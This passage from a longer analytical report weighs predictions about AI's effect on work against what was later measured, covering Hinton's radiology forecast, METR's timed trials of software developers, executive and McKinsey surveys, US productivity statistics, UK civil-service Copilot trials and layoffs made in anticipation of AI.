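Law and insurance currently prevent most hospitals from testing that. American regulators let software assist a doctor if it matches products already on the market, but software that works alone must also recognise and reject any scan it cannot handle. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. A hospital that has to pay a radiologist to check and sign every report saves much less by using AI. Medical insurers have also been reluctant to pay for fully autonomous readings. But payment rules can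 also encourage the use of software. Medicare's $7 payment helped to spread the old mammography software, and Medicare kept paying extra until 2018, long after large studies had found no benefit.

### Which part of the forecast failed

Hinton has accepted much of the criticism. In May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it "a bad prediction". He had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and had based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans.

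Hinton's forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up best. Software surpassed radiologists on some narrow tests well before 2021, and by 2026 a large trial had shown that it could safely replace many second readings of mammograms. It has not taken over the full range of scans, partly because most of the products Mousa reviewed in 2025 looked for a single condition in one type of image. Adoption was slower still, and by one estimate only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. The advice to stop training radiologists was the worst part of the forecast. It would probably have been wrong even if AI had learned to read every scan on time, because radiologists' other work remained and demand for scans was growing.

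Gans thinks the outcome should reassure people in other jobs, because radiology looked unusually easy to automate. That inference is weak for jobs that lack radiology's legal protection or for which demand cannot grow much. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre workers, since customers will not complain much more just because answering complaints is cheap.

The prediction about reading scans may still come true. Hinton expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. Progress in mammography may be slowing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but still to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Some of those may have been invisible or absent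 when the image was taken, so no reader could have found them. Other AI systems are becoming broader, and some can now draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*).

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has said he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three. That would move his original five-year date to about 2031, when doctors who began radiology training in 2026 will be qualifying. If the revised date is right, their prospects will depend on how much of the job is work other than reading scans, and on whether hospitals are allowed to let software sign the reports.

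## The trial that timed software developers with and without AI

Hinton's forecast about radiologists took years to check, but researchers have been able to check forecasts about software developers within months. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experienced programmers how much time AI would save them on particular tasks, then compared how long they took with and without it. AI made them slower, but they still believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

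### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

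Each developer listed work the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in tasks of up to about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task.

Defining the task before the coin toss leaves much less room for a problem with earlier field experiments, which had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work. Those counts can rise even when developers get no more done, because AI writes wordier code or because people split one job into several.

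On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, so METR gave the developers basic training. On tasks where AI was not allowed, they could still use a search engine. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. They also usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check whether they had followed the rules and see how they spent their time.

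### The slowdown and the forecasts

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent longer. A plain comparison of average times gives a 34 per cent slowdown, but random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, and the 19 per cent estimate corrects for this. Because the range only just excludes zero, the trial is stronger evidence that AI did not speed these developers up much than that it slowed them by any exact amount.

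Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts did worse, although METR described the trial to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates that tasks took about 56 per cent longer than the developers had expected, since the actual time ratio of 1.19 divided by the forecast ratio of 0.76 is roughly 1.56.

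The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts for each task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is perfect.

With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They lost the most time on the tasks they knew best, where the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. Since they were free to ignore the AI, overconfidence must also have played a part, unless they knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. Some did say that working with AI took less effort.

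Other experiments from the same period or earlier found large gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that a tool that suggests code as people type raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. In another trial, on a well-defined task, participants underestimated how much they had gained, putting it at about 35 per cent when it was more.

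### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using *coding agents*, AI systems such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out a whole programming task. METR (2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (plausible range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

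Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing by hand. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves her 4 hours out of 20, or 20 per cent. If she leaves two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 2 hours out of 16, or 12.5 per cent, and if she leaves out all four, it falls to zero.

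This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. They might have withheld tasks that AI made more pleasant rather than faster. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away regardless of their views on AI. Still, developers are unlikely to be wrong that AI saves time when it cuts a job from 20 hours to two, so METR's interpretation is more likely.

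The trial had other faults. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long either job had taken. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models materially sped developers up, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much.

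As a substitute for a timed trial, METR (2026) had an AI model review 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The staff appeared to be between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The researcher who did the analysis treated those figures as a soft upper limit and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

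### Speed and value

People who have a coding agent do different work from people who don't, and this makes a gain in speed hard to interpret. Between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. (By the same measure, the 18 per cent saving in the second trial is a speed of about 1.2.)

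An example from a note by METR (2026) shows how both answers can be correct. A developer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and preparing *pull requests* (packages of code changes submitted for colleagues to review), which take five hours each. She averages four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up the documents. If she still splits her day equally, she now produces four of each.

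Without AI, her new day's output would have taken 4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours, so by that measure she is 3 times as fast. But her old day's output, which took 8 hours, would now take 4.8, so she is only 1.67 times as fast at the work she used to do. The change in value normally lies between these figures and depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that having a lot of one is not much use without the other, it rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a factor of 2.24.

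The gap can be much wider. An academic might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and work as before for the rest. The academic's speed would be 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what it was, even if hardly anyone visited the website. METR calls something that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Such work seems to be common. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), users of coding agents described much of what they did with them as exploration, unfamiliar work or jobs they would otherwise have put off.

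Even the answers about value describe perceived gains, and there are reasons to discount them. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier slowdown, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed a tenfold gain on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

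Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The trial's participants believed much the same thing about their speed and were wrong. The respondents may still have been right about March 2025, since they were mostly different people doing different work.

The same problem arises when a company measures output directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what this meant for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and only coding has become faster, a standard economic model gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. But developers in the first trial wrote more lines of code when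 they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the estimate falls to around 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the researchers, though some METR colleagues disagree. This can be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

### From more code to finished software

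In June 2025, the last month covered by METR's first trial, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The decision was based on anticipated gains, and the best evidence then being gathered was against it.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and found that the announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the study linked a gain of about 50 per cent to AI, which is large but well short of the doubling the company recorded. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when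 and how much to use the tools.

The additional pull requests were larger than the old ones, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The increase put a strain on code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, but this is only partly reassuring because a company can't reverse a mistake until somebody notices it.

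AI tools also increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180 per cent. Yet with all three, the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases, the packaged versions that users install, by 30 per cent.

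Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work humans still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

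The pattern is similar inside firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that engineers submitted 23 per cent more pull requests after their firm adopted coding agents. The number of tasks they completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers requested changes more often. These estimates are lower than those for individual adopters partly because they average engineers who used agents heavily with those who ignored them.

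Better models may not remove the bottleneck. Between 12 June and 1 July 2026, an American export-control order cut off customers' access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new model, and left them with weaker ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the interruption to compare Fable 5 users with developers who had never used it, measuring the share of each group's pull requests that were merged. It concluded that the stronger model did not get more work done. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the study compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how these developers would have managed without AI.

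*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the newest randomised trial, which studied social scientists rather than software developers. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who had not adopted coding agents access to Claude Code, with two free months of use. After six months they had started 14 per cent more data-based projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. A later effect is still possible, because six months is a short time to finish a paper and some of the control group were also using AI. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no commercial reason to want the trial to find no increase in papers.

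Some trials have still found no gain in speed. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a very small industrial test in which developers with an agent finished only 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit on the first day and were not faster than colleagues without one on any task.

Speed can also cause problems later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 developers understood their code less well after working with AI, except when they used it to explain things. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agents helped people get an initial task right but did not help them extend the code afterwards. The great advantage of METR's original developers was their familiarity with their own projects, which a team that delegates most of its programming to AI may gradually lose.

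### Using the 2025 result in late 2026

A manager who rejects coding agents today because AI slows developers by 19 per cent is relying on a test of tools that most developers have since replaced. By May 2026 METR was reporting that agents could complete some software projects that take people days or weeks. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues warned against applying the figure to new projects or unfamiliar code. The effect of old, complicated projects on the result may last longer than the effect of the models tested. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest.

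The gap between developers' beliefs and the measured effect is now more useful than the slowdown itself. Developers who had just spent many hours with the tools thought they had worked faster when they had worked slower, so a firm should not plan its staffing around employees' reports that they work twice as fast. Subtracting a fixed 40 percentage points would not correct those reports, because people in other trials erred in the opposite direction. The firm would do better to track a measure close to what customers receive, such as working features, starting before it introduces the tools.

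A clean repeat of the 2025 trial may no longer be possible. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself so that developers cannot withhold any. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but the people who rely on AI most would then be even harder to recruit.

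## What executives and ministers expect and what has been measured

Few employers time their staff as METR timed the developers in its study. When executives and ministers decide how many people to employ, they rely mostly on their impressions of what AI has done and their forecasts of what it will do. Several surveys since 2025 have recorded both, and one was repeated a year later, after the forecast period had ended.

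### Little effect so far, much more expected

The widely quoted finding that nine in ten executives have seen no effect from AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

Surveys of executives are vulnerable to impostors. By one earlier estimate, impostors can make up as much as 80 per cent of respondents to a paid online survey of a specialised group. The American and British panels, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the Bank of England, do not pay respondents, and recruiters first telephone each person to confirm their job and company. Executives also have some reason to stay on good terms with a central bank. The German central bank draws its panel from the official business register.

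Across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. The average reported effect was a productivity gain of 0.29 per cent and no change in jobs. For the next three years, the same executives forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs.

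Most of that forecast comes from a small group of optimistic executives. Sixty per cent of executives expected no effect on productivity, 25 per cent expected a gain of less than 5 per cent, and 12 per cent expected a larger gain. The researchers counted the smaller gains as 2.5 per cent and the larger ones as 7.5 per cent. The 12 per cent who expected larger gains therefore contribute 0.12 × 7.5 = 0.9 percentage points, well over half of the total. The average would fall to about 0.5 per cent if their firms gained nothing, and rise to 2.3 per cent if their firms gained 15 per cent each.

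About 3,000 working-age American employees answered the same questions in December 2025 and, on average, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent and productivity by 0.9 per cent over three years. American executives, who were more pessimistic about jobs than the four-country average, forecast a 1.2 per cent fall in employment, 1.7 percentage points below the employees' forecast. Executives are the better guide on employment because they know more about their firms' plans and can make their own forecast come true by not hiring. They are not necessarily better judges of what AI can do. They used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, slightly less than the employees did, and 28 per cent did not use it at all.

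Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by pointing to the panels' record. Over the past decade, executives who predicted faster growth in sales or staff generally got it. But the slope of that relationship is only about 0.5, so a firm that forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another firm's grew, on average, only about 5 points faster. An average can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are too spread out, so the slope is not a reason to halve the 1.4 per cent. The executives also had no comparable record with AI. They forecast their total sales every year, but here they had to estimate how much of a future change one new technology would cause.

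The past three years are an unreliable guide too, because firms were barely using the technology for much of that time. In Britain, where the survey began earlier, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent between early 2025 and the following winter, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Over the same period, the productivity gain they expected over three years rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent and the job losses they expected rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent, though 89 per cent of British executives still reported no effect on productivity.

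### Perceived and implied gains

A second survey asked about productivity in two ways, which makes it possible to check the answers against each other. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 734 executives at American firms around the end of 2025, most of them chief financial officers. One question asked how far AI had changed output per worker. The answer is the perceived gain. Other questions asked how far AI had changed the firm's revenue and its total employment, and from these the researchers calculated the implied gain:

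implied gain = AI-attributed revenue growth − AI-attributed employment growth.

Suppose an executive says that AI raised revenue by 3 per cent and allowed the firm to employ 1 per cent fewer people. The implied gain in revenue per employee is 3 − (−1) = 4 per cent. Dividing 103 by 99 gives 1.040, so the subtraction is accurate enough for small changes. If the firm had instead hired 3 per cent more people to serve its new customers, the implied gain would be zero.

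The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6 per cent. The average perceived gain, reported in the researchers' *Internet Appendix*, was three times as large, at 1.8 per cent. For 2026, the executives expected an implied gain of 1.8 per cent and a perceived gain of 3.0 per cent.

Both the lower and the higher figure are opinions. The revenue growth used for the lower one did not come from the firms' accounts, which would not show how much of it AI had caused anyway. An executive who credits AI with a sale that would have happened without it inflates the implied gain as well. The comparison shows that the executives' answers were inconsistent, because what they said about productivity was too high for what they said about revenue and staff.

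Some of the inconsistency may come from the questionnaire. The executives chose from bands, starting with "little to no change" and then 1 to 5 per cent. Small revenue gains could easily be missed this way, because a firm that owed 0.8 per cent of its revenue to AI would probably count as zero, while one that owed it 1.2 per cent would count as 3. The wording matters as well. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, and their American executives put the gain at less than 0.3 per cent over three years. Financial executives asked about "output per worker" reported six times as much for a single year. The two groups were different people, but executives may also take "output" to mean finished work rather than money from sales.

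The financial executives expected AI to reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 per cent, with a plausible range from 262,000 to 741,000. Executives at large firms expected their firms to shrink, while those at small firms expected slight growth. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles. The largest implied gains tended to be at firms that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers rather than to cut labour costs.

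### A forecast of job cuts and its result

Most of these predictions cannot be checked until 2028, but the consultancy McKinsey has asked about a shorter period. In the summer of 2025, 32 per cent of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce total headcount by at least 3 per cent within a year. In May and June 2026, only 14 per cent reported that it had done so, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Even so, 39 per cent of respondents in 2026 forecast a reduction for the coming year.

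The drop from 32 to 14 per cent is unlikely to be due to a change in the sample. The two surveys mostly reached different people, with 1,753 answering the question in 2025 and 1,521 in 2026, but Tinkoff and colleagues say that the pattern was the same among the 552 people who completed both.

It is unclear whether the organisations that expected cuts were the ones that made them. If every cut was forecast, 14 of every 32 forecasts, or 44 per cent, came true. If organisations that predicted a cut were no more likely than others to make one, only 14 per cent of forecasts came true. McKinsey could find out by matching the two sets of answers from the 552 people.

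The title of McKinsey's shorter summary, *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, overstates the evidence. The percentages are shares of respondents, not jobs, so a company that cut 20,000 jobs has the same weight as one in the same country that cut 20. Respondents worked at every level, and 13 per cent did not know whether AI had changed their organisation's headcount. Some of those who did answer may have been describing cuts that management made in expectation of AI, before it was doing any of the work.

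Respondents also overestimated growth. In 2025, 13 per cent expected AI to increase headcount, and a year later 8 per cent said it had. Two-thirds reported little or no change, compared with the 43 per cent who had expected none. Optimists and pessimists alike seem mainly to have misjudged how fast organisations change. Although most respondents reported little or no effect on jobs, the overall balance was negative, with the share reporting a cut 6 percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. S&P Global found almost the same balance among private firms worldwide, with the share reporting job losses over the past 12 months 5 points higher than the share reporting gains.

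Applying the 2025 error to the new forecast would lower it from 39 per cent to about 17. This is a rough guess based on a single year, and there is a reason to expect the next year to differ, since the share of large organisations widely using AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent between the two surveys.

### Delay or overestimate?

In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of all respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share had not changed since 2025, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale.

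Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is delay. They cite the *productivity J-curve*, a theory that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in 2021. A new general-purpose technology is of little use until a firm has trained its people, reorganised its records and redesigned its procedures. This work takes up hours now and raises output later, but accountants mostly treat it as a cost, so the firm looks less productive while the work is under way. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

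A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sales of $20m. In the first year it moves five of them from their usual work to rebuilding its order system around AI, and sales fall to $19m. Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, but if the new system is worth the $1m it cost in lost sales, total output has not fallen. In the second year the five return to their old work, everybody is 8 per cent more productive, and sales reach $21.6m. Measured productivity rises by almost 14 per cent, which overstates the gain because the first year's figure was artificially low. The official figures therefore understate the benefits of a technology at first and exaggerate them afterwards.

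There is a historical precedent for the theory. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up strongly in the late 1990s. A fairly small amount of hidden work would also be enough to explain the present gap. The difference between a perceived gain of 1.8 per cent and an implied gain of 0.6 per cent is 1.2 per cent of a worker's time, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Employees could plausibly spend that long learning to use AI and setting it up.

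Baslandze and colleagues add that the perceived gains for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they studied, as one would expect if revenue followed about a year behind. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that they believe in this delay.

The other obvious explanation is that people overestimate what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought they were working faster but were working more slowly. The executives' perceived gain and implied gain could also both be correct. If every firm in an industry gets faster and competition forces them all to lower their prices, output per worker rises while revenue per worker stays the same, and the difference goes to customers.

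The simplest way to get data that could separate these explanations is to ask the same financial executives at the end of 2026 how AI affected their revenue and staff that year. An implied gain near 1.8 per cent would support the delay explanation, and another of 0.6 per cent would count against it. Supporters would have to say in advance how long they expect the delay to last, because otherwise they could answer any low result by saying that the gains will come later.

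Payroll and tax records would be better evidence than another opinion survey. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should show gains earlier than similar firms that adopted it in 2025, but about as long after adoption. Researchers could also record the hours employees spend on training and redesign. Under the J-curve, the gap between perceived and implied gains should be widest where those hours are highest, and it should close when the training and redesign are finished. If people are simply overestimating the gains, the gap will remain. Counting physical output, such as insurance claims settled per clerk, would reveal gains hidden by lower prices.

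McKinsey's survey provides weak evidence of such a pattern. Only 6 per cent of respondents said that AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5 per cent of its operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. But this difference does not show that the redesign caused the gains, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. Yotzov and colleagues' plan to repeat their national surveys twice a year is more promising, because it will produce forecasts and outcomes from the same panels.

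### The official productivity figures

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. An annual rate shows how much productivity would rise if the quarter's growth continued for a year. The actual rise over the three months was about 0.9 per cent. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3 per cent.

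Growth over a full year is a steadier measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is healthy but not unusual. In early 2026 the Bureau put average growth at 2.2 per cent a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. Almost half of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

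These figures make the financial executives' forecast hard to accept for the whole economy. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the executives' answers to represent the whole economy, and the weighted answers implied an expected productivity gain of 1.9 per cent for 2026. If AI had added that much to national productivity over the year to September, everything else that makes workers more productive would have added only about 0.2 per cent. More likely, the executives were too hopeful, some of the revenue was gained at competitors' expense, or the benefits are late. Yotzov and colleagues' American executives expected 2.3 per cent over three years, or less than 0.8 per cent a year, and the official figures do not rule that out.

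The productivity figures cannot confirm it either, because revisions can be almost as large as the effect. When the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, that revision alone raised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 from less than 5 per cent to 5.2 per cent, and average growth over the business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

### British savings planned before the evaluations

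Governments have even less evidence than firms, because they do not sell most of their services and so have no revenue from which to calculate an implied gain. In January 2025 the British government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could bring more than £45bn a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. Ministers later cited the figure to argue for AI, although it covered digitisation in general, including changes that need no AI. It also combined cash savings, such as from cancelled contracts, with the value of officials' time.

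The best-known evidence on time saved came from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. About 20,000 civil servants used it in the last three months of 2024. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service reported that participants estimated they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

Twenty-six minutes is 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour working day. Across 20,000 people it adds up to nearly 8,700 hours a day, the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff. But the time is spread across all 20,000, so a department could abolish 1,170 posts only by reorganising the work so that fewer people could do all of it, which is the costly first stage of the J-curve. Otherwise officials will use the time to write longer papers, answer more emails or go home on time, some of which is worth having but won't reduce the budget.

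The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation of Copilot over the same three months, with 1,000 licences. Most users were satisfied. In observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it, and wrote emails very slightly faster. They made presentation slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. However, it said that measuring productivity had not been a main aim and that it had collected little data on it, so the result does not rule out a gain.

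In March 2025, before either report was published, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that departments would cut their administration budgets by 15 per cent by the end of the decade, and said she was confident that the civil service could lose 10,000 jobs. The spending review of June 2025, published nine days after the 26-minute figure, raised the cut to at least 16 per cent after inflation and set out almost £14bn a year of efficiency savings by 2028–29. The Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation later that summer, after the budgets were fixed.

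AI was only one of the ways departments were supposed to find these savings, and ministers might have imposed the cuts without it. A tight budget can also force a department to redesign its work to make use of spare minutes it would otherwise have left unused. The risk is that the budget falls on schedule even if the software doesn't produce the savings, and the department then has to do less or ask its remaining staff to do more.

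The official bodies that scrutinise government were more worried about outdated computer systems than about AI itself. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2024 that few public bodies had got beyond small-scale use of AI. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the auditors' work, warned that out-of-date systems and poor data were holding AI back. An estimated 28 per cent of central government's systems were obsolete by the government's own definition, and about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The committee also found no systematic way for departments to learn from one another's trials.

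These findings are more relevant to the £45bn than the Copilot trials are. An assistant that drafts emails can run on top of almost any office system, but automating a benefit claim or a tax query means connecting software to the records themselves. Replacing an obsolete system takes years and costs money before it saves any. To credit AI with a saving, an auditor would need to know what the service cost beforehand, what the department spent on licences, training and new systems, and which posts or contracts it then did without. Users' reports of the average minutes they saved don't include this information.

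## Staff cuts made in expectation of AI

Many companies have cut staff before seeing what AI can do, just as British ministers fixed their budgets before the evaluations of AI came out. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Thirty-nine per cent said their organisation had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21 per cent said it had made large ones. Another 29 per cent were hiring fewer people for the same reason. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

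The last figure, 2 per cent, is the share of organisations that made large cuts because of AI in use. It leaves out any smaller cuts made for that reason. Readers often mistake it for the share of AI job cuts that rest on results. The headline of the press release, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), makes this mistake easy, because it compares the 2 per cent with the 60 per cent of organisations that made anticipatory cuts of any size. Comparing only large cuts gives 21 to 2, or about ten to one. The 60 per cent may also include cuts that had not happened yet, since the survey report refers to "actual or planned" reductions in a passage quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

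The four answers add up to 91 per cent. If each executive could choose only one, at most another 9 per cent made smaller cuts because of AI in use. Counting cuts of every size, the ratio of executives who cut staff in expectation of AI to those who did so because of AI in use is therefore between 60 to 11 and 60 to 2. Even the lower ratio is more than five to one, so the main finding still holds.

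### Why other surveys find so little effect

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not changed employment at their firms. Both surveys can be right, because an executive who dismissed workers over what AI might do next year can truthfully answer that AI has had no effect if it has not done any of those workers' tasks. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about the overall effect, so a firm that cut clerks and hired engineers might report no change.

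The samples also differ. Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI. Ninety per cent said their organisation got moderate or great value from it, while only 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents credited it with any operating profit. Large firms also expect more job losses than small ones. S&P Global attributes this partly to employees at small firms working in several functions at once, which makes it harder to abolish a whole role.

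Small differences in wording also affect survey results. In Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, 31 per cent of respondents said they had already slimmed their headcount because of AI, more than twice the 14 per cent in McKinsey's survey. McKinsey counted only organisations whose total headcount had fallen by at least 3 per cent because of AI, whereas a firm that left one vacancy unfilled could tell Chief Executive it had slimmed its headcount.

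Davenport and Srinivasan founded the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm, and its partner Scaled Agile sells AI training. Both businesses stand to gain from the finding that organisations with trained staff get the most from AI, although the warning against early cuts has less obvious commercial value. Applying the survey's percentages to all employers is a bigger problem. If 21 per cent of all employers had cut a tenth of their staff, about 2 per cent of all jobs would have gone, yet executives in Yotzov and colleagues' more representative panels reported no change on average. The survey is therefore better evidence of why enthusiastic organisations cut staff than of how many organisations made cuts.

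### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

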